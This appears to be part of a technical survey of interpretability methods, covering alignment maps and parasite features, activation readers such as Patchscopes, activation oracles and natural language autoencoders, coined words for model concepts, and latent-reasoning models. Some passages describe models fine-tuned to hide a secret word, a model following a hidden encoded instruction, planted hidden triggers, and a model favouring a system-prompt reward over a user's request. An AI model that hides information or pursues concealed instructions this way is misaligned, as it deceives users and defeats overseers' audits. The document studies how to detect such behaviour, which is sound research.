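The researchers also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for the two algorithms that compute equalities first. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which suggests that the variables become harder to manipulate there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. More worryingly, the most flexible map scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

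Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps perfectly matched an algorithm using this variable to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

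Philosophers have met this problem before. Geiger and colleagues recount that early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects their states. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Looser mappings also make it easier to say that a system represents something, so the non-linear dilemma affects claims about representations as well as algorithms.

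### Swaps through dormant pathways

Linear maps avoid the worst of these problems but can mislead in other ways. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap has its effect through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, but doesn't affect later layers. The second controls the output, but is 0 for every input. Swapping either entry alone therefore doesn't change the output. But DAS can select the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). For the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), its formula gives (0, 1). This changes the output by setting the second entry to 1, even though the network never uses this pathway on its own.

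Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a swap can be valid even if it uses directions that later layers ignore. If a network stored a sum along (0.6, 0.8) and the next layer read only the first neuron, the second neuron would have no effect, but the network would still store the sum along (0.6, 0.8). If the reply is right about this case, a swap should be judged by whether the part that changes the output also varies with the variable in normal runs. The first neuron does vary with the sum, whereas in the illusion the part that changes the output doesn't vary with the variable.

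*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases that are harder to detect because both directions are active in normal runs. One test tried to match Pythia-1B to a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The model has information about the subject's gender and a direction that controls the verb's number, but English grammar doesn't connect the two. The alignment map connected them anyway, and swapping in the activation from a feminine subject made plural verbs more likely.

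The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions. A rotation alone worked less well, though they prove that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

The rule about gender is harmless because nobody would believe it, but the carry in *MIB* is a reasonable hypothesis, which makes the problem more serious. In one pair, the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, so the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B where rotations had failed, but it had again joined two separate directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without and a perpendicular one that shifted the answer by ten.

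Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is not conclusive, but it is good evidence that Llama doesn't rely on these dimensions to add. The same information about the carry could also shift answers by amounts other than ten, which makes sense if the map creates the connection but would be strange if Llama used that information to carry. Llama may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form.

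Plotting the two dimensions can help identify parasite features. For the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the two kinds of prompt differed along a direction perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even a swap that follows the network's normal pathway may fit more than one algorithm. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same network, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues note.

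Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a system receives four yes-or-no inputs. One algorithm checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and returns "yes" if the results agree. Another algorithm also checks the first two, but it computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step and then copies it to the output.

Anyone who knows whether the first two inputs match can work out the final answer from whether the last two match, and vice versa. A one-to-one relabelling therefore converts the states and corresponding interventions of one algorithm into those of the other. If the alignment map may include this relabelling, both algorithms pass the same tests, although only one has a variable for whether the last two inputs match.

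Non-uniqueness is a different problem from parasite features. An algorithm's only alignment with a network could still be parasitic. Two algorithms could also both correctly describe a network's normal computation at different levels of detail, in which case there is no need to reject either.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

Restricting the alignment map to rotations rules out the extreme cases in the theorem, as well as the nonlinear relabelling of the four-input system. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend linear maps only when there is reason to expect linear storage.

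Researchers face the same trade-off when they choose a probe, and they can use similar controls. If a map scores as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the network has learned.

A restricted search can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit additions. In two versions of a language model, swaps produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

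Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low. For the same reason, *MIB* has a private test set with names that don't appear in the public data.

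The map has to be tested on new inputs that separate the proposed variable from anything else the map could use. Held-out examples of the same kind are not enough, because the maps for untrained networks and the parasite features both passed such tests. For the network that computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, a researcher could train the map on multipliers of 2 and 3 and test it on 7, or change the multiplication to a subtraction. The map should still work if it has found the sum, but probably won't if it has only learned which answers to produce.

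Average accuracy can also hide where an alignment works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and looks for groups of inputs with many links. A score of 80% might mean that the algorithm describes the network perfectly on one kind of input and hardly at all on another. The researcher can then limit the claim to the first kind and look for a different algorithm for the rest.

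When several explanations still pass, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest preferring those that are simpler or that unify more facts, qualities that philosophers of science call explanatory virtues. A fair measure of simplicity must count the alignment map as well as the algorithm, just as a description-length comparison of sparse autoencoders must count the dictionary. "Add, then multiply" is a simple algorithm, but if the map contains a table of every question and answer, the explanation as a whole is more complicated than the network's behaviour.

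Unification is a reason to prefer variables that also explain results outside the task in which researchers found them. For example, Feucht and colleagues could copy the sum in Llama-3.1-8B from ordinary additions into questions about months. One variable therefore explains results in both tasks, whereas separate explanations would make the successful transfer a coincidence.

These preferences can't guarantee a true explanation, because a trained network may compute something in a needlessly complicated way. They are most useful when they lead to new predictions. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that questions about implementation and representation are best explored together with generalisation and prediction. If two algorithms predict different outputs for some intervention, a researcher can perform it to compare them. If they agree on every feasible intervention, the simpler one is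 easier to use, but the experiments give no further reason to think the network implements it.

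## Sentences and new words as descriptions of activations

An interchange intervention can test a claim about what a vector represents, but someone has to come up with the claim first. A language model can help by describing the vector in sentences, which can express far more than one existing token. Another proposal is to coin new words for concepts that models have and people lack. On these views, a representation is interpretable if a description in sentences is true of it, or if people can learn a word for it. In practice, though, descriptions and words are often tested by whether another model can use them, so they can pass without any person understanding them.

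### Patching a vector into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses models to read activations without extra training. A vector recorded on one text is patched into a second prompt at a placeholder, such as the "x" in "The largest city in x", and the model continues the text. If the vector came from the last word of "United States", the model may write "New York City". The logit lens is a special case in which the recorded vector goes straight into the last layer.

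One experiment followed how Vicuna 13B processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". It took the vector at "Wales" from different layers and inserted it into a second prompt, which listed a few names with descriptions and left the last description for the model to write. With the vector from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With the vector from layer 4, it described a royal title, and with the one from layer 6, it described Diana. Vocabulary projection works poorly on such early layers, and a probe would have needed "Diana" and "royal title" among its labels.

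Patching was significantly more accurate than linear probes on six of twelve tasks with the model GPT-J, and worse on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, patching scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the comparison favored patching, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of target layer, while the probe made one prediction and often had few training examples.

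The layers after the patch can also add information. The vector for "United States" may identify only the country, and the model may then retrieve the city while it processes the second prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the vector, not that the vector stores all of it.

### Training a reader to answer questions

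A model that has not been trained to interpret inserted vectors often does so poorly when they appear in an unfamiliar place. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that when averaged activations from documents were patched into a prompt asking for the topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A different prompt recovered some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

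In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. To get questions with known answers, the researchers instruct a target model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations. A second copy of the model, the reader, then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. According to Barez and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model writes the instructions, questions and answers, and it is uncertain how well the reader generalises.

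Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied data and called them activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they change the activation *h* at each placeholder to

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where *v* is the recorded vector. If *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). A recorded vector of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of *v* but not its length.

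The training set had about a million examples. It included Pan and colleagues' questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the recorded positions. The last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate examples from any text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, they used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle, which had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, found the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens, found it 4% of the time. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden, encoded instruction. The oracle scored 59%, and the best earlier method that used the model's internals scored 52%. But on one of the three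 secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

An oracle with 21% accuracy is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented and vague answers by training on text the target model had generated, improving the conversational data, supplying activations from more layers and changing the injection formula. These changes made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

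### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles depend on training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by scoring a description on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both language models. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and returns a vector. Training minimises the average squared error,

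$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Every activation is scaled to length 1, so the squared error between two activations is 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this form as the reward. A rebuilt vector with a cosine of 0.92 to the original has an error of 0.16. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.64, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75.

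Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the activations, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to use them. The Claude autoencoders reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Their descriptions also became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

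A good reconstruction doesn't require a true description. Suppose the verbalizer describes recipes as texts about dogs, and texts about dogs as recipes. The reconstructor can learn to undo the swap, and the reconstruction error stays the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general argument that a description may contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still misdescribe it.

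Experiments support the distinction. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, which skipped the training on summaries, the text became nonsense while the FVE rose. The readable style therefore comes largely from the verbalizer's starting point and from a penalty for drifting away from it.

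To test for a private code between the two models, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on the exact wording or order. But a code that swapped dogs and recipes would also survive translation, and ruling it out requires checking whether the descriptions are accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the descriptions' claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved. In a typical error, the description named a particular source when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true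 claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time. A grader also has to penalise safe but empty statements. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives almost no credit for "this is a text about a topic", which is true of nearly every activation and so doesn't help tell them apart.

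Checking a description against the text can't settle every case, because an activation might represent something the text doesn't mention. If a description says a baking recipe is about dogs, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls it "implausible" rather than false, since nobody can completely rule out that it is true of the underlying computation.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to rebuilding a single vector from each description. If one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1), the best single guess for either description is (0, 0), with an error of 1. Both descriptions therefore get the same reward, although they carry different information. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution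 of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gains in useful information and curbed the growth of false claims.

### When the reader supplies the answer

Suppose a researcher gives a reader model the target model's activations for "United States" and asks for the currency. The target model may already have retrieved "dollar", in which case the answer reveals something about the target model's processing. But the activations may identify only the country, and the reader model may supply the currency from its own training. A fluent, correct answer therefore doesn't show that the target model had retrieved the currency.

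Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving a model the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64% on six tasks of this kind, a reader trained with LatentQA also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, the trained reader 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. Earlier studies had used these tasks as evidence for both methods, but success on them requires no information about the target beyond its input.

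Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the trained reader on most of the tasks. This doesn't prove that readers answer by reconstructing the prompt, but it shows that the activations contain enough of the prompt to make this possible.

A stricter control gives the target model facts that the reader was never given. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people, then tested the reader on those people using activations from prompts that didn't contain the answers. When people's attributes fitted their names, the trained reader identified the country of origin 72% of the time. The text-only baseline scored 36%, so the name alone was often enough to guess the country. The reader's accuracy fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled among the people,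 and to zero when they were made up.

They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the reader had learned the made-up facts. A faithful reader should have been unable to answer, because the target had not learned them. The reader's accuracy averaged about 27% over six attributes, compared with about 24% when both models had learned such facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains part of both figures. The similarity still suggests that the reader's own knowledge mattered more than the target's.

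Activation oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models, but not the oracles, on shuffled biographies. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training set, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles had never seen these facts, so the improvement must come from better reading of the activations. The oracles are still far from reliable, although the facts may be hard to recover by any method. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

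Tests on models with a secret word need another control. If the recorded activations cover a hint such as "it has leaves", the oracle can guess "tree" from the hint alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore makes every target give the same neutral reply, whatever its secret word. Any information about the word must then come from the activations, not the wording of the reply.

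These controls test where a description's content comes from. To test whether the target model uses that content, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

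The edit could have made "mouse" more likely simply because the new description contained the word. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit never mentioned a particular answer, so it probably changed how Claude represented the reward.

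### What a person learns from a description

In an autoencoder, one model writes the description and another uses it, and both can succeed without a human reader. The best evidence that people gain something from these descriptions is an investigation by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

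The researchers had found the cause of a behaviour, which they could state and check without the autoencoder. They still didn't know how the activation encoded "Russian" or how later layers used it. Karvonen and colleagues accept the same trade-off for oracles, which make it simple to ask questions but don't show the mechanism behind the answers. Descriptions are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. A reader may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

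### New words for a model's concepts

Descriptions in existing words can mislead even when a reader reports honestly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If researchers find a neuron that tracks the tone of film reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. Calling the concept "sentiment_M" would remind them that it is the machine's concept and that they still have to find out how it differs from the human one.

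A new word also encourages a useful level of detail. A word for one exact pattern of activations would almost never apply, and a word as broad as "thing" would convey little. Words that people keep using fall between these extremes, and they combine with other words. For example, someone who has learned "good_M", a word for a model's concept of a good answer, can ask for an answer that is "good_M but short".

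Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description can replace any new word. They concede that this may be possible for every concept, but reply that conversation would be hopelessly cumbersome without short names, as it would be if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but a weaker claim than their title makes. If a paragraph can express the concept, people can understand it in their existing vocabulary, though less conveniently.

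Another objection is that models' concepts will become more like ours as the models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the concepts of systems that surpass people to become less like ours. They cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters' success suggests that people can learn a concept that is foreign to them.

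### Training a word and asking what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) test a way to create such words. They add an entry to a model's vocabulary and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt comes with one response that shows the concept and another that doesn't, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

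The researchers then ask the model what the word means. The model could make up its answer, so they test the answer by replacing the new word in the prompt with it, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the fraction of the gap that the replacement closes between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

For example, Gemma 3 4B normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training examples for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, closing (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. The table gives the main experiment's scores in percent.

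| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long text | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short text | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, the descriptions 83% and the best synonyms 39%. Single existing words were therefore poor substitutes, while sentences often worked well. But a high score doesn't make a description equivalent to the new word. For wrong answers, the description had a stronger effect than the new word. For the habit of using "like", Gemma learned the new word almost perfectly but described it badly.

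These seven concepts came from people, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. It does not yet show that people can learn a new word for a model's concept. The method also starts from examples of behaviour rather than from an activation. To apply it to an unexplained direction in a middle layer, researchers might collect responses with the direction strengthened and weakened, then train a new word on the difference between the two sets.

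"Lack" is the clearest example of a model passing the test when a person would not. It also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Someone could use "lack" to get short answers every time without knowing why it works, so successful control is not enough to show that a person has understood.

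Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that naming a concept is different from understanding it, and they don't claim that new words guarantee a faithful account of the model. They count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful. Their experiment with good_M partly meets this standard. They trained the word on answers that a Gemma model had itself rated highly or poorly. Requests for "extremely good_M" answers produced text that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". The answers they examined included an effusive recipe for the positive version and a refusal to give one for the negative version. A person can start to learn from such examples what Gemma rates highly.

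The chess study is the better answer because its learners were people. In a similar test for a word like good_M, people would see some examples, then predict which of two new answers the model would rate higher. If they succeeded on unfamiliar topics, and did better than people who had seen only the English word "good", they would have learned something about the model's concept.

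## The criteria tested on models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models are a useful test for these criteria because their intermediate steps have no text to read. Arithmetic problems have known intermediate results, so researchers can check interpretations against them. Several groups have tried vocabulary readouts, patching, linear maps and an oracle on two designs, Coconut and CODI, and the tests don't always support the same conclusion about a vector.

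### How Coconut and CODI produce their vectors

A model that writes out its reasoning turns each last-layer vector into a token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the token. After a marker that opens the reasoning, the last-layer vector at one position becomes the input at the next:

$$z_k = h^{(L)}_{k-1}$$

where $z_k$ is the input at position *k* and *L* is the last layer. After a fixed number of steps, six in most of these experiments, a second marker closes the reasoning and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. CODI, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the same but passes each vector through a small trained MLP before feeding it back.

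Both methods train on written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps, and each stage of training replaces one more written step with a vector until none are left. CODI trains a single network to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors, and penalises differences between its hidden states in the two modes just before the answer. Neither method specifies what an individual vector should contain.

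### Whether the answer depends on the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their vectors. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, inserted the closing marker after zero to five steps, and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost never needed any of the vectors. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning on the same puzzles before the answer settled. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its reasoning.

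Training improved the models' accuracy on the puzzles, but reasoning in vectors when they answered added almost nothing. With GPT-2, Coconut had scored 98.0% on one set of puzzles, ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model that answered directly, but only Coconut had trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer directly, in writing or through vectors, using the same weights and data for all three methods. On both sets of puzzles, Coconut was exactly as accurate when it answered directly as when it reasoned in vectors, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points.

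The same comparison makes the arithmetic result less clear. Latent reasoning beat direct answers by 5.9 points in one of the four three-mode models and by 0.9 in another, but did slightly worse in the other two. A model trained only to answer after six vectors may do badly with fewer partly because it wasn't trained for that situation. In a separate experiment, latent reasoning raised a three-mode CODI model's accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 67.8% to 83.3% on another, but made no difference on common-sense questions. How much a model relies on its vectors therefore varies with the task and the training.

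*The Illusion of Superposition?* also found that fine-tuned models could solve ProsQA puzzles without their vectors. Each puzzle has rules such as "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a blicket", a fact such as "Rex is a dax", and a question such as "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?" Removing all the latent steps from four fine-tuned Coconut models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point.

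Yet these vectors are easy to read. When a model writes its steps, "wug" dominates the readout early and "blicket" dominates at the end. In the fine-tuned Coconut model based on GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first vector to the last. The token-level criterion would count every vector as interpretable, and the label would be correct. But the model had apparently found the answer while processing the question and then copied it from vector to vector, with almost no effect on its final output.

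Someone who started with the readout could easily have mistaken this copy for the reasoning itself. Researchers therefore need evidence that the model uses a vector before they interpret it as a step in the model's reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe follow this rule and look for solutions only in the arithmetic vectors.

Removing a model's vectors doesn't always show whether the model uses them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that a model may keep its accuracy without its vectors either because it can't use them or because other circuits take over. Replacing a vector with one from a different problem can help distinguish these cases. If the model normally uses the vector, a conflicting value should disturb the answer, even if the model could have answered correctly without any vector.

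### Several candidates in one vector

When a model reasons in text, it must choose one token at a time, whereas a vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. If Rex is a dax, and every dax is both a wug and a zug, one vector could represent "wug" and "zug" together, and the next could represent everything that follows from either. This would be a breadth-first search, which explores all the options one step away before those two steps away. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's vectors this way.

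*The Illusion of Superposition?* defines this superposition of candidates as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible token continuations, which is different from the superposition of features. The study tested for it in models with no extra training, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch.

The first test used Soft Thinking, a method that averages token embeddings in proportion to their probabilities and feeds the average back:

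$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

In QwQ-32B, replacing one such mixture with the embedding of its most likely token barely changed the model's internal states. The original and altered states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is unsurprising, because the mixtures contained little besides their top token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%. The alternatives were also often trivial, such as "(" and "{".

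The researchers therefore gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The entropy of the readout still collapsed in the last layers, but it stayed high in a network with random weights. The collapse developed gradually over pretraining. They conclude that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to commit to one token. Coconut feeds back the last layer's vector, so a collapse there would limit what it can pass on, though earlier layers could still hold a mixture.

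The fine-tuned Coconut models copied the answer as a shortcut. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates. These were small transformers trained on a version of ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary. Their readouts changed from step to step, giving the most weight to the correct next item and some to the wrong neighbours. Removing the latent steps cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In a repetition with three random seeds, it cut average accuracy from 96.0% to 30.9%. It also cut the accuracy of a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 from 91.2% to 34.1%, so size alone probably doesn't explain the shortcut in the fine-tuned models.

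These drops may overstate how much reasoning the models do in the vectors. The models learned in training to name the first item on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. With no vectors, a model may name an item near the start of the path instead of the answer. That would explain a score of 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The readout is also ambiguous. If a vector gives "wug" 60% and "zug" 40%, the model may be following both options, or it may be following only one and the split may reflect uncertainty about which is right. To tell which, a researcher could remove "zug" from one vector and check whether the items that depend on it disappear from the next vector.

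A vector should need to be wide to hold several candidates, and width did matter. Among models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per vector scored 72.4%. The narrower model still scored 70.0% without its latent steps, so it hardly used its vectors. However, it was also deeper, which may have helped it solve puzzles in a single pass.

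### Reading a whole solution as tokens

Arithmetic is a fairer test of readouts because the models depend more on their vectors there. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut on GPT-2, the first vector's readout had 3 and 10 just below a formatting mark, and the second had 30 at the top. The fourth had 5 and 8 just below a formatting mark, the fifth had 40 at the top, and then 70 appeared.

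For Coconut on GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens and found the original reference solution for 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. The share rose to 65% when they accepted any valid solution and to 93% when they allowed inputs to come from the question.

The other three models were much more sensitive to the rule about inputs. Their success rate was 65% to 71% when inputs could come from the question and 8% to 17% when they could not. These models mostly store results and leave the inputs in the question, where attention can reach them. Under the stricter rule, most of their solutions would count as unreadable even though the intermediate results are there. The multiplication and addition signs rarely appeared in any of the models, so the search ignored them.

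The control with solutions to unrelated problems is fairly easy to pass, because such a solution usually has different inputs and a different answer. A harder control would combine the numbers in the same question incorrectly, such as 10 × 8 and 5 × 3. The search also found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, but an incorrect solution was more strongly present in those cases.

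Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need a reference solution. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in each readout as the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced it from numbers in the question, numbers in the previous readout, or earlier results. For the 30 in Carmen's problem, one candidate is 10 × 3. The method then changes an input in the question and runs the model again. If Carmen takes 11 minutes per crossword instead, the readout should change from 30 to 33 if the 30 came from 10 × 3, but probably not if it came from another calculation.

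Each step gets three such checks. In Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a full solution for 93% of the correctly answered problems when it required one successful check per step, 84% when it required two, and 67% when it required all three. Verified solutions were much rarer when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points, so the lack of one could help flag answers that deserve less trust.

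The checks cover only 460 problems in which every number is different and is a single token.

Changing the question is an intervention, so this evidence is stronger than a match with a known solution. It shows that the number in the readout depends on the inputs as the calculation predicts. But, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept, it doesn't show that the model later uses that number.

### Swapping the intermediate results

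A patching experiment from December 2025 directly tested the criterion of use on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first result clearly on the third latent vector and the second on the fifth. Most of the other readings had low probabilities and were hard to interpret.

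The experimenters replaced one vector at a time with an average over other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate results, accuracy didn't change. If they had different ones, accuracy fell only when the replaced vector was the third or the fifth. The last two vectors could even be random without lowering accuracy.

They then tested a more exact prediction. If they replace the fifth vector in the team problem with the average for problems whose second result is 20, a model that uses that vector as the algorithm requires should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Such answers became much more common than with random replacements, but the overall rate was not very high. The question still contained the original numbers, from which the model could partly work out the answer.

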